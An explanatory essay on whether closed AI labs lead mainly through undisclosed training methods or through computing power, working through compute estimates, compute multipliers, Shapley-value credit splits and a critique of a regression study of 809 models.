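# Secret Methods or Scale: Why Closed AI Labs Are Ahead

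## What the dispute is about and the terms it needs

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a very large number of examples how pieces of text, code and other data tend to follow one another, then produces output piece by piece. The strongest models come from three American companies: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. All three are closed labs, meaning that they sell access to their best models over the internet but do not release the weights (the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that make up the finished model) or a full account of their training methods. People disagree about why these companies lead. Some credit methods the labs have developed and kept secret, while others credit computing power and the money that buys it.

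The closed labs publish little and have stayed ahead for years, as one would expect if they had valuable secrets. But other developers keep matching their scores within months and then release the models for anyone to download. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) puts the delay at about three months in early December 2026. If rivals can do without a secret after three months, either it is less valuable than it seems or the labs must constantly replace it. Computing power is also an incomplete explanation, since at least some of the developers who catch up use fewer chips.

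*Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) distinguishes open-weight models, whose trained weights anyone can download and run, from open-source models, whose makers also release the training data and code. DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen, the best-known Chinese families, are open-weight only. None of the sixteen notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with the data recipe that the standard definition of open source requires. So a company can release a model's weights and still have secrets. Anyone who downloads the weights can work out the model's size and internal layout, but not which data it was trained on or which behaviour the developer rewarded.

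Closed labs hold the frontier, meaning the highest capability of any publicly available model at a given date. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 on the Intelligence Index, a composite of benchmarks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. In mid-November, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon third, with 60. The order depends on the test, and *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra first on its own set of 206 professional tasks. The best open-weight model is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it 46 points in October. Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December, leads among American open-weight models. Amazon (2026) reports that Ergo scored 65.4 on software tasks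 from Amazon's own businesses, against 85.3 for Claude Opus 5.5, a closed model that is not the strongest Anthropic sells. These comparisons cover only released models, and as Raschka points out, labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

### How developers make a model

Training begins with pretraining. The developer gathers text, much of it from the internet, and splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model guesses the next token, and the training program compares the guess with the actual next token and slightly adjusts each of the model's parameters (also called weights) in the direction that would have improved the guess. This happens trillions of times. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which publishes the recipe for a family of models, reports that even the smallest was trained on 5.03 trillion tokens. A second phase of about 0.6 trillion tokens then taught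 it to handle longer documents.

A pretrained model can continue almost any text, but it is not very good at following instructions. It gains that ability in post-training, which usually has two parts. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on example requests paired with good answers, some of which people write or select. The procedure is the same as in pretraining, except that the error can be computed on the answer alone, as in the experiments of *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026). In the second, reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, eight to each problem in those same experiments, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. Scores are easiest to assign where a machine can check the result, as in mathematics or programming. Real recipes have more steps. The model in the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), for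 example, went through two rounds of fine-tuning and then several of reinforcement learning.

Post-training used to be a small addition but has become a large part of the work. Moonshot's two latest models illustrate the change. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, concludes that Moonshot built K3.1 Pro on the same 2.8-trillion-parameter base as its predecessor and changed mainly the post-training. Moonshot says it put substantially more computing power into reinforcement learning, across hundreds of kinds of task at once.

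A training "method" is usually more modest than the word suggests. When the K2-Horizon team applied its reinforcement learning recipe for mathematics to its smallest model, the model's answers lost their variety, which leaves this kind of training with little to choose between. The team fixed this by alternating mathematics with coding, which *K2-Horizon* describes in one sentence. If the team had kept the fix private, it would have been a secret method, which in this dispute means an undisclosed idea or procedure that would help a rival who received a written description of it.

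### Counting compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in the run that produced a model. The unit is the FLOP, one operation such as an addition or a multiplication. A simple rule gives a good estimate for pretraining:

C = 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The 6 arises because each parameter takes part in about two operations per token when the model makes its guess, and in about four more when the training program works out the correction. The small K2-Horizon model has 0.881 billion parameters, leaving aside those that merely translate between tokens and numbers. Its pretraining therefore took about 6 × 0.881 billion × 5.03 trillion operations, or 2.7 × 10²² FLOP.

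Many large models use a design called mixture of experts, in which only some of the parameters work on any given token, so for these models N should include only those parameters. K2-Horizon's largest model has 376 billion parameters by the same count but uses about 24 billion at a time, so each token takes roughly a sixteenth of the compute that the full size would suggest. The rule also leaves out the work of generating trial answers during reinforcement learning, so it underestimates the compute for recent models.

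A more basic problem with closed models is that outsiders do not know N or D. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) had to take its figures for the large proprietary models from one website's estimates, which it describes as subject to substantial uncertainty. Much of the disagreement persists because the labs do not publish the numbers that would narrow it.

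Training compute is also only part of what a lab uses. Research compute is what it uses for experiments, failed runs and generating data, excluding the final run. People confused the two over DeepSeek's V3 model. DeepSeek reported 2.788 million chip-hours of training, which at two dollars an hour comes to $5.576 million. Gregory Allen pointed out in 2025 testimony to the US House science committee that this sum covered only the final, successful run and none of the hundreds of experiments before it. Since labs find better methods through experiments, a lab's methods partly depend on how many chips it has, so "secrets" and "scale" are not fully separate explanations.

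### Scaling laws and compute multipliers

A scaling law is an experimentally observed pattern in which a model's error falls smoothly and predictably as training compute grows. In the simplest form, log(error) = a + b × log(C), where C is training compute and b is negative, so each tenfold increase in compute cuts the error by the same proportion. If b were −0.05, that proportion would be about 11 percent, and each further 11 percent cut would take ten times as much compute as the one before.

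*On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a January 2025 essay by Dario Amodei, illustrates a compute multiplier with training costs. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic and was among the first to document scaling laws, while at OpenAI. In his example, a model that costs $1 million to train solves 20 percent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40 percent and a $100 million model solves 60 percent. A better method that cuts the cost of reaching 40 percent from $10 million to $5 million is a 2x compute multiplier, because the old method would need twice the compute to do as well. A lab could keep the savings, but in Amodei's experience labs spend them on a stronger model. On these figures, a lab that still spent $10 million would gain about six percentage points, because each tenfold increase adds 20 points and a doubling is about three-tenths of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic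 scale.

Amodei counts compute in dollars, so a cheaper chip or better use of existing chips also shifts the curve. Researchers more often count operations, in which case a faster chip makes no difference. *LeRoPE* (2026), a paper on how models keep track of word order, follows the usual procedure, which is to train models of several sizes with the old and new methods, plot error against compute for both, and estimate how many times more compute the old method needs to reach the new method's error. Such measurements are expensive, and the model sizes in this paper were a factor of ten or more apart in compute. Straight lines between points that far apart overestimate this multiplier.

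The multiplier can vary with the amount of compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) calls it compute-equivalent gain and defines it as a function f(C), where the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. A method might have a multiplier of 1.1x in a small experiment and several times that in a frontier run, in which case a single quoted multiplier is only the value at one amount of compute.

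Effective compute is training compute times the multiplier of the methods in use, and benchmark scores reflect this product. In Amodei's example, one lab spends $100 million with ordinary methods, and another spends $50 million with a private 2x multiplier. Both models solve 60 percent of the tasks, so an outsider who sees only the scores cannot tell which lab spent more and which had the private multiplier. The dispute about closed labs is largely about how to split effective compute into training compute and multiplier when the labs disclose neither.

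### Secrets, scale, or both

The case for secret methods is that many small improvements add up. According to Amodei, every frontier company regularly discovers ways to get more from the same compute. These are frequently small gains of around 1.2x, sometimes 2x, and very occasionally 10x. Thirteen 1.2x gains would come to more than 10x if they combined fully, which they may not. Each would seem minor by itself, but a rival without any of them would need ten times the compute. Amodei guessed that improvements of all kinds added up to about 4x a year. If that is right, a lab whose methods were a full year ahead of the public ones could do with one chip what a follower did with four. On this view, open-weight models catch up because followers adopt last year's methods while the leaders move on to new ones, and investors fund the biggest clusters for the companies that already have the best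 methods.

Those who credit scale can accept most of this and still deny that the methods stay private for long. Researchers change employers, open-weight developers publish technical reports, and separate teams hit on the same idea. A method that spreads within a year is a poor explanation for a lead that lasts many years, whereas few companies can buy tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips. The best statistical support comes from Mertens and colleagues, who studied 809 models released between 2022 and 2025. The training compute of the top models rose nearly 5,000-fold over that period, and the researchers attribute 80 to 90 percent of frontier performance to compute. This is strong evidence for the period studied, but the data stop in March 2025 and exclude models that reason at length before answering, so they provide little evidence about the large reinforcement learning runs that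 came afterwards.

A mixed position between these is probably the most common among researchers, though nobody seems to have polled them. It holds that private methods are real and valuable, that compute matters more at the very top, and that the two are hard to separate because each makes the other more useful. The same study fits this position too. Mertens and colleagues found clear differences in efficiency between developers, with the largest practical effect in small, cheap models, and MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026) accordingly presents the answer as depending on where one looks. If some multipliers also grow with scale, stolen methods would be worth less to a lab with few chips, and a company with many chips but old methods would be wasting much of its compute.

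"Secret sauce" is a loose term for all this. In the usage of Mertens and colleagues it takes in any efficiency that goes with a particular developer, including good datasets and excellent engineering as well as undisclosed techniques. For a rival these are quite different obstacles:

- An undisclosed method is only information, and one departing employee might carry it out of the building.
- Compute takes money and a supplier willing to sell.
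- Private data, such as records of how customers use a product, would be easy to copy but are hard to obtain lawfully or to recreate.
- Human expertise, in the sense of specialists who write example answers and grade the model's attempts, is for sale to anyone with the budget.
- Engineering means keeping many thousands of chips busy and noticing early that a run is going wrong. Much of it is tacit know-how, the skill of people and teams that a written description does not transfer.

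A lead could come from any of the five, and even a lab ahead on all of them may not know which matters most.

The answer matters to rivals, investors and governments. A rival has to decide whether to put its next billion dollars into chips or into hiring. Investors want to know whether today's leaders can keep charging more than the makers of free models, which is doubtful if anyone with enough hardware can match their models. Governments have to decide what to guard. Amodei argues for strict controls on chip exports to China on the grounds that the strongest future systems will need millions of chips. Those controls would do much less against a country that had the chips but lacked the methods. In that case, governments would need to protect the labs' files and staff.

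## Dividing credit between methods and compute

Only some of what people call "secret sauce" could explain a lasting lead. Three questions help identify which secrets could: whether the secret can be written down on a page, whether a departing employee can take it along, and whether it still gives an edge once published.

| Kind of secret | Fits on a page? | Leaves with an employee? | Still an edge once published? |
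|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | Yes | Yes | Only until rivals have applied it |
| Detailed recipe | No | In part, unless the employee copies files | Some, while rivals adapt it to their own chips |
| Knowledge of what failed | Each failure does, the full record does not | Mostly | No, since everyone can skip the same experiments |
| Tacit know-how | No | In part, since some of it belongs to the team | Yes |
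| Private dataset | No | Only by copying files | Little, unless the law keeps rivals from using it |

An idea can be both very valuable and very short. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), from the think tank RAND, reports no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to protect. It gives the example of the attention mechanism in the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and says someone could give this idea away in a phone call. In 2022 Google DeepMind published another short idea, known as Chinchilla scaling, which is that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text for the compute they used. People at Anthropic and OpenAI already knew this, according to Buck Shlegeris's essay *How useful is the information you get* (2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood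 Research.

Some ideas spread without being published. OpenAI kept its first reasoning model, o1, secret for ten months, but once it was released, anyone who used it could see that it reasoned at length before answering. Several other labs built reasoning models within months of the release, sometimes with several times less training compute, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from the research group Epoch AI. A small change to the training procedure may not be visible to users, so the secrets that last longest are probably minor changes of this kind.

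A complete training recipe can run to tens of thousands of lines of code, much of it written for one lab's chips and one size of model. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 essay, guesses that this sort of tuning could make a hasty first version 20 times more efficient, and might still yield a further threefold gain many months later. These are an outsider's guesses, but they suggest why a rival with different hardware would have to redo part of the work even if it had the code.

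Knowing what failed saves research compute. Shlegeris thinks OpenAI staff knew well before outsiders that just doing more reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks would not bring massive gains. A rival could learn this from a single sentence, which might save it months of expensive experiments. The savings could be large because labs use most of their compute for experiments. But the rival might also skip a method that failed in another lab's setup and would have worked in its own.

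The best evidence on tacit know-how comes from laboratory physics. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) traced how a new type of gas laser spread from a Canadian defence laboratory to seven laboratories in Britain. The equipment was fairly cheap, and the Canadians published papers and received visitors. Several people had tried to build the laser from written sources alone, but Collins found nobody who had got one to work that way. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory that already had a working laser, or had hired someone who had worked there.

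Concealment was part of the reason. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that what you publish is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". But the people with working lasers also did not know which details mattered. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very precise. A British laboratory found such electrodes impossible to make. Another filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, and an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, both with complete success.

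In a later case, Western physicists took about twenty years to repeat a Russian measurement of how long sapphire crystals ring when struck. A Glasgow team succeeded in 1999, during a Russian colleague's second visit. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) lists five kinds of knowledge that pass through personal contact, only one of which involves deliberate concealment. Experts also leave out things they do not realise a newcomer needs to hear, and do things that matter without noticing.

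A rival can copy software exactly, unlike a laser, so tacit know-how probably counts for less in AI than in these cases. It still helps researchers decide which experiment to run next, or whether a strange result is a bug. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes research programmes as dependent on trust, institutional knowledge and teams that work together. If so, a rival that hires one person gets only part of what that person's team could do.

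### Documents without chips, and chips without documents

Two thought experiments start with a rival that has a tenth of the leader's computing power and knows only the public methods. In the first, the rival receives every document the leader has, including code, internal reports and records of failed experiments, but no chips. In the second, it receives enough chips to match the leader, but no documents. It does not receive the leader's datasets in either case.

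Those who credit secret methods for the labs' lead expect those methods to be very valuable to rivals. Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, estimates that stealing American labs' methods would help China as much as having a computing cluster at least ten times larger. Aschenbrenner also predicted that the gap between open and closed models would grow much wider now that the leading labs had stopped publishing, unless the secrets leaked. In late 2026, open-weight models are only about three months behind. Either the methods leaked, rivals found their own way to similar results, or the secrets were worth less than he thought.

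Those who credit compute expect the rival with the documents to stay well behind. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and Epoch AI doubts that copied innovations can make up for a gap of that size. Even a company that understood a new model on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train its own, while the leader kept improving. The essay also points out that copying works in both directions, and that a method that helps both sides equally leaves a tenfold gap unchanged. That is a good argument about ordinary copying, but it does not apply to this thought experiment, where the leader already has all the methods and only the rival gains. The documents would narrow the gap by whatever the methods are worth to the rival, and the disagreement is over whether that is closer to 2x or 10x.

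The value of a stolen recipe also depends on who receives it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that it is valuable only to someone with enough compute, data and engineering talent to use it. Someone without these could still sell it to a better-equipped developer, or use part of it to fix a specific weakness.

The two sides also disagree about how a rival with the chips but not the methods would fare. If compute is what matters, this rival should come close to the leader after a training run or two. It could also run the experiments needed to find the missing methods, so its disadvantage should shrink with time. Aschenbrenner's essay implies nearly the opposite. He expected labs to run short of training text, at which point even far more compute would not produce a better model without new ideas. A rival with old methods would then gain little from its chips.

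Neither thought experiment involves people moving between labs. Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by former OpenAI staff, is close to a real example of know-how without chips. When prominent employees left in January 2026, some of them to return to OpenAI, Fortune (2026) named limited access to computing power as a possible reason. But a former OpenAI researcher told the magazine that money was a bigger factor, so the departures are weak evidence that chips matter.

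### The arithmetic of credit

Suppose the leader has 10x the rival's compute and methods worth 4x. Its effective compute is then 40x the rival's. The documents would leave the rival 10x behind, and the chips would leave it 4x behind. Because the two advantages multiply, dividing the credit requires logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

log 40 = log 10 + log 4, or 1.60 = 1.00 + 0.60

Methods earn 0.60 out of 1.60, or 38 percent of the credit, and compute earns 62 percent.

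The calculation works only if each improvement is counted once. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives an example of double counting. A lab's training runs use 60 percent of its chips' theoretical speed. The lab buys more chips, connecting them causes delays, and the figure drops to 40 percent until engineers bring it back to 60. The engineers could fairly call this a 1.5x improvement. But if the lab had doubled its number of chips, it would now be performing twice as many operations as before. Multiplying 2x for compute by 1.5x for methods would give 3x instead of the correct 2x. Since training compute means operations performed, the whole 2x belongs to compute, even though the lab needed good engineers to achieve it.

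A harder problem arises when the value of a method depends on scale. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, two methods of this kind make up 88 percent of the efficiency gains it estimates for 2017 to 2023. Suppose, then, that the leader's methods are worth 4x at the leader's scale but only 2x at the rival's. The leader is still 40x ahead, but the credit now depends on the order in which the advantages are added:

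- If compute comes first, it adds 10x. The methods then add 4x, and their share is 38 percent.
- If the methods come first, they add 2x. Compute then has to account for the remaining 20x, and the methods' share is log 2 / log 40, or 19 percent.

Both are correct descriptions of the same lead. The 40x consists of 10x from compute alone, 2x from methods alone and another 2x that appears only when the two are combined. No fact about the labs determines how to divide the credit for that last factor. The usual solution is to average each one's contribution over both possible orders of adding them, which gives methods 28 percent of the credit. This average, called the Shapley value, splits the joint factor equally on a logarithmic scale. It is a reasonable convention, but it does not predict how much a rival would gain from being given the methods or the compute. The separate results for each order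 are more useful for that.

Researchers have used Shapley values to divide the credit for progress in several areas of AI. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) attributes roughly 30 to 55 percent of the improvement in image recognition to compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found weak evidence that compute has mattered more than methods since 2014.

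Mertens and colleagues use the Shapley value to divide up differences in scores among the models they studied. Their regression relates scores to compute, release date and developer. These factors overlap because some developers consistently use more compute than others, and the overlap tends to be credited to whichever factor enters the calculation first. The Shapley value averages over all the possible orders, so the result doesn't depend on which factor comes first. However, the analysis can't account for methods that are worth more at larger scale, because the regression gives each developer one multiplier for models of every size.

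### What "mainly" means

Whether closed labs lead "mainly" because of compute also depends on which models are compared. The same regression gives opposite answers to two reasonable questions. The first is why the best model at the end of the period scored so much higher than the best model at the start, which compares Meta's Llama 2 70B with OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The second is how developers came to reach a fixed, modest score with about a fiftieth of the compute, which compares Google's Flan-UL2 with Nvidia's Minitron 4B. The scores are from MMLU-Pro, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning. The contributions are in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the score to its shortfall from 100 percent.

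| Contribution in log-odds | Best model: 30.2% to 84.6% | Small model: 16.6% to 18.0% |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Methods shared across the field | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| The developer's own efficiency | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Features of the individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

The first column of numbers shows how AI got this good. At the frontier, compute accounts for more than the whole gain, because GPT-4.5 used its compute less efficiently, relative to Llama 2, than its developer and date would predict. The second column shows why a good-enough model is now cheap. Reaching the fixed score took less compute, so methods must account for the whole improvement, and slightly more than half of their contribution was specific to the developer.

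Neither column shows why one lab is ahead of another today. That requires comparing labs at a single date, which leaves out the progress they have all made. Suppose the leading lab has 1.1x as much compute as its rival, along with private methods worth 2x. Methods would then get 88 percent of the credit for its lead, even if compute had produced nearly all the progress both labs made in the preceding years.

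A small multiplier can therefore decide who is first. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put the growth of frontier training compute at about fivefold a year and the gain from better methods at about threefold, so effective compute grows about 15-fold. At that pace, the time that a multiplier m is worth, in months, is

12 × log(m) / log(15)

A private 2x multiplier puts a lab about three months ahead. A 1.2x multiplier, the size that Amodei describes as common, puts it about three and a half weeks ahead. A 2x gain is small compared with the nearly 5,000-fold growth in the compute of top models, about 8 percent as large on a logarithmic scale. But a lab that had it would reach each new score three months before an otherwise equal competitor, and could sell the best model available in the meantime. The lead would be longer if growth slowed. If compute stopped growing and methods still improved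 threefold a year, the same 2x would put the lab seven and a half months ahead.

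## Statistical estimates of how much each developer's own methods add

If two models came out at the same time and used the same training compute, but one scores higher, the difference must come from how their developers trained them. Repeating that comparison over hundreds of models gives a rough multiplier for how much each developer's methods add, without requiring inside information. Mertens and colleagues' study of 809 models is the most thorough so far, and the source of the claim that compute explains 80 to 90 percent of frontier performance. That claim is less reliable than it sounds, mainly because the study relies on doubtful compute figures for the largest models.

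### The data and the equation

The 809 models came out between October 2022 and March 2025. Most are from a public leaderboard for which the company Hugging Face ran the same tests on thousands of open-weight models. The leaderboard had no closed models and lacked several of the largest open ones, so the researchers took 87 more from TIGER Lab, the group that created the MMLU-Pro exam. They looked up the number of training tokens by hand. The sample is less varied than its size suggests, because 770 of the leaderboard's entries are built on only 211 base models. Only 122 of the 809 models come from the ten developers the study treats as major.

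MMLU-Pro is multiple choice, so the researchers first correct each score for lucky guesses. They then fit this equation, where y is the corrected score as a fraction and C is training compute:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + β × log₁₀(C) + period + developer + model

The left side is the score in log-odds, which stretches the scale near its ends, so going from 90 to 95 percent counts for more than going from 50 to 60. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, had found that an S-shaped curve of this kind describes well how scores vary with compute.

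On the right side, β is the slope, estimated at 0.789, so each tenfold increase in compute adds 0.789 to the log-odds. C is compute, calculated as 6 × parameters × tokens. The period term represents progress shared across the field. It takes one value for each of three release periods, which last nine months to a year each. The developer term is a constant for each major developer, measured relative to a group of small developers. The model term is the gap between a model's actual score and the score expected from its compute, date and developer.

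To turn any of these effects into a compute multiplier M, one asks how much extra compute would have raised the score by the same amount. Multiplying compute by M adds β × log₁₀(M) to the log-odds, so

M = 10^(effect / β)

The effect for the last period, from July 2024 to March 2025, is 0.692. Dividing it by the slope of 0.789 gives 0.877, and 10^0.877 is about 7.5, so a developer in the first period would have needed about 7.5 times the compute to match a model from the last. Because the quotient is an exponent, modest errors change the result a lot. A slope of 0.6, for example, would give 14 times.

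### Differences between developers

Across all 809 models, compute accounts for 32 percent of the variation in scores and the developer for 14 percent. Another 47 percent is unexplained variation between individual models. Among the 122 models from major developers, compute's share rises to 45 percent and the unexplained share falls to 36 percent. Shared progress accounts for at most 10 percent in any sample, while the developer's share reaches 34 percent in one of the narrower samples. These percentages describe the spread of scores within a sample, and compute will always look less important when the models in the sample used similar amounts of it. The percentages therefore don't measure how much compute matters in general.

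The developer effects bear more directly on the dispute. The table shows each one as a multiplier relative to small developers. The intervals are the effect plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, converted to multipliers without accounting for uncertainty in the slope.

| Developer | Effect in log-odds (standard error) | Multiplier | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1.41 (0.07) | 61x | 41x to 92x |
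| Microsoft | 1.41 (0.09) | 60x | 37x to 99x |
| 01.AI | 1.07 (0.16) | 23x | 9x to 57x |
| xAI | 0.89 (0.75) | 13x | 0.2x to 950x |
| OpenAI | 0.81 (0.69) | 10x | 0.2x to 550x |
| Anthropic | 0.74 (0.66) | 9x | 0.2x to 380x |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 0.67 (0.20) | 7x | 2x to 22x |
| Google | 0.63 (0.20) | 6x | 2x to 19x |
| Meta | 0.54 (0.28) | 5x | 1x to 23x |
| DeepSeek | 0.28 (0.22) | 2.3x | 0.6x to 8x |

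The study's data are consistent with OpenAI being anywhere from five times less efficient to 550 times more efficient than a small developer. Anthropic's interval is nearly as wide, so the study has no usable estimate of how much methods add at two of the three leading closed labs. Google's estimate is more precise, but it is no higher than the estimate for Qwen, which releases its weights.

The intervals are probably so wide because OpenAI and Anthropic trained much larger models than the small developers. To compare them, the regression has to apply its estimated slope across three or four tenfold increases in compute. The slope's standard error is 0.19 per tenfold increase, which adds up to an error of 0.6 to 0.8 in the comparison, about the size of the standard errors for OpenAI and Anthropic.

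Comparing large models only with other large models avoids most of this. Mertens and colleagues ran the regression separately on the 61 major-developer models with above-median compute. It estimated that OpenAI was about 4x more efficient than either Google or DeepSeek, and Anthropic a little over 2x. These are plausible sizes for a private lead, but they could easily be due to chance, because the differences behind them are only 0.2 to 0.3 in log-odds and the standard errors on the individual effects are 0.2 to 0.35.

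The same regression also casts doubt on whether each developer has one characteristic efficiency. Nvidia ranks first in the full sample but last among the larger models, where its estimated efficiency is more than 20,000 times lower than that of Meta, the next lowest. That estimate can't be right and probably reflects one or two odd models. Qwen ranks first among the smaller models and eighth of ten among the larger ones.

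Models from the same developer also differ a great deal. After accounting for compute, date and developer, a model at the 90th percentile uses its compute 41 times more efficiently than one at the 10th. Some of this gap comes from specialisation, since a model tuned for programming may do poorly on a general exam, and some must come from errors in the compute figures. Even so, if the leading developers had methods that reliably gave a large advantage, their models would probably differ less in efficiency.

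### The frontier result

The 80 to 90 percent figure refers to the best models. The study estimates that compute accounts for 77 percent of the score of Llama 2 70B, the top model of the first period, and 88 percent of the score of GPT-4.5, the top model of the last period.

A share like this depends on the amount of compute chosen as a baseline, because the equation uses the logarithm of compute, which has no natural zero. The published coefficients reproduce both percentages if the baseline is 10¹⁸ FLOP, a tiny training run by the standards of these models. With a baseline of 10²² FLOP, which is equally valid and still far below the compute used for either model, the shares would be 52 and 81 percent.

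The gain from one model to the other doesn't have this problem, because the starting point cancels out. The earlier breakdown of that gain, which totals +2.5 in log-odds, includes +2.9 from compute and -1.3 from GPT-4.5's apparent inefficiency. This is better evidence that compute dominates at the frontier, but it depends heavily on how much compute GPT-4.5 used, which OpenAI has not disclosed.

Mertens and colleagues use 10^27.6 FLOP, or 4 × 10²⁷. For large closed models, they took parameter and token estimates from LifeArchitect.ai, a website run by the analyst Alan D. Thompson (2026), not the Thompson who co-wrote the study. His estimate of 3 trillion parameters for xAI's Grok-3 matched the number that the company's chief executive later gave, but he warns that an estimate of 2 trillion could mean anything from 1 to 3 trillion, or even 4. Training compute is calculated by multiplying parameters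 by tokens, and Thompson's token estimates start from his parameter estimates, so an error in the parameter count tends to carry over into the token count.

Epoch AI estimates GPT-4.5's compute at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a sixtieth of the study's figure. It inferred this from benchmark scores, using a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average for models with known compute. Using such a figure here is also somewhat circular, because the regression then explains scores by a quantity estimated from scores. Thompson's estimates have a milder form of the same problem, because he treats jumps on MMLU-Pro and similar tests as one clue to a model's size.

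Hardware estimates give a more independent check. Epoch AI separately estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. At 40 percent of the chips' peak speed, a reasonable rate for a large run, that comes to between 1.2 × 10²⁶ and 5.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At that speed, 100,000 chips would have needed more than three years to reach the study's figure.

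The next table recomputes the contribution of compute with each estimate, keeping the published slope.

| Basis for GPT-4.5's compute | FLOP | Contribution of compute | Share of the gain | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The study's figure | 4 × 10²⁷ | +2.9 | 115% | −0.4 |
| Chips and training time | 1.2 to 5.6 × 10²⁶ | +1.7 to +2.2 | 68 to 89% | +0.8 to +0.3 |
| Benchmark scores | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | +1.5 | 59% | +1.0 |

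Compute is still the largest contributor in every row, but its contribution no longer exceeds the total gain. GPT-4.5's apparent inefficiency also shrinks, from −1.3 to between −0.7 and −0.1 on the hardware estimate. Some of that inefficiency was probably real. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at programming than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic.

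Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the 16 models that depend on the website's figures. DeepSeek V3 then becomes the top model of the last period, at 73.2 percent, and compute contributes +1.5. The researchers conclude that scale remains the dominant source of progress. However, their compute figure for V3 appears to be about 18 times too high, so the check is less reassuring. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The study's figure of 10^25.8 FLOP matches six times the total number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Using only the 37 billion active parameters gives 10^24.5. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP does not include V3, which is consistent with the lower figure.

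The correction changes the result substantially. The rise from 30.2 to 73.2 percent is a gain of 1.8 in log-odds (the study's table prints 2.5, which doesn't match its own scores). With the corrected figure of 10^24.5 FLOP, compute contributes about 0.5, or roughly a quarter of the gain, and better methods of some kind must account for the rest. The mistake would also make DeepSeek look less efficient than it is, which may be why it comes last in the table of developers. OpenAI has not said whether GPT-4.5 is also a mixture of experts, but if it is, the same mistake could explain part of its improbable compute figure.

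So the frontier result depends on the model. For GPT-4.5, compute probably accounts for well over half of the gain. It accounts for much less for DeepSeek V3, whose developer had far fewer chips than OpenAI. Although DeepSeek V3 was more efficient, it reached only 73.2 percent, clearly behind GPT-4.5's 84.6 percent.

### What a developer effect contains

Nvidia's multiplier of 61x is probably due in large part to how the study counts compute. The data include Nvidia's Minitron 4B, which is also the end point of the study's other main result, a 50-fold fall in the compute needed to reach a normalised score of 15 percent. *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (Muralidharan, Sreenivas et al., 2024) describes how Nvidia made the model. The researchers started with a finished 15.6-billion-parameter model that Nvidia had trained on 8 trillion tokens. They measured which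 parts contributed least to its output and removed them, then retrained the smaller model on 94 billion tokens to imitate the original's predictions.

The study puts Minitron 4B at 10^21.4 FLOP, which matches the compute for the retraining alone (6 × 4.2 billion × 94 billion = 2.4 × 10²¹). Training the original model took about 7.5 × 10²³ FLOP, some 300 times as much. Google's Flan-UL2, the starting point of the comparison, took 1.3 × 10²³. The compute needed for this score therefore fell 50-fold if only the retraining is counted, but rose about sixfold if the original model's training is included.

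It would be unfair to count all of the original model's training compute against Minitron, because Nvidia could also use that model directly and made an 8-billion-parameter version from it. Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that their method reduced the compute needed to train the whole family of three models by a factor of 1.8, which is useful but much smaller than 50x. Nvidia also published both the method and the weights, so the method is not secret. The study's developer effect does not distinguish undisclosed methods from those that a company had published but rivals had not yet adopted.

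Leaving out the teacher model's compute can produce almost any multiplier. In *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model that learned from DeepSeek's R1 scores 86 percent on a mathematics competition, slightly above a 235-billion-parameter model that took nearly 60,000 times the training compute. The larger model has only about 30 times as many parameters, so the rest of that ratio must come from counting just the short last stage of the small model's training.

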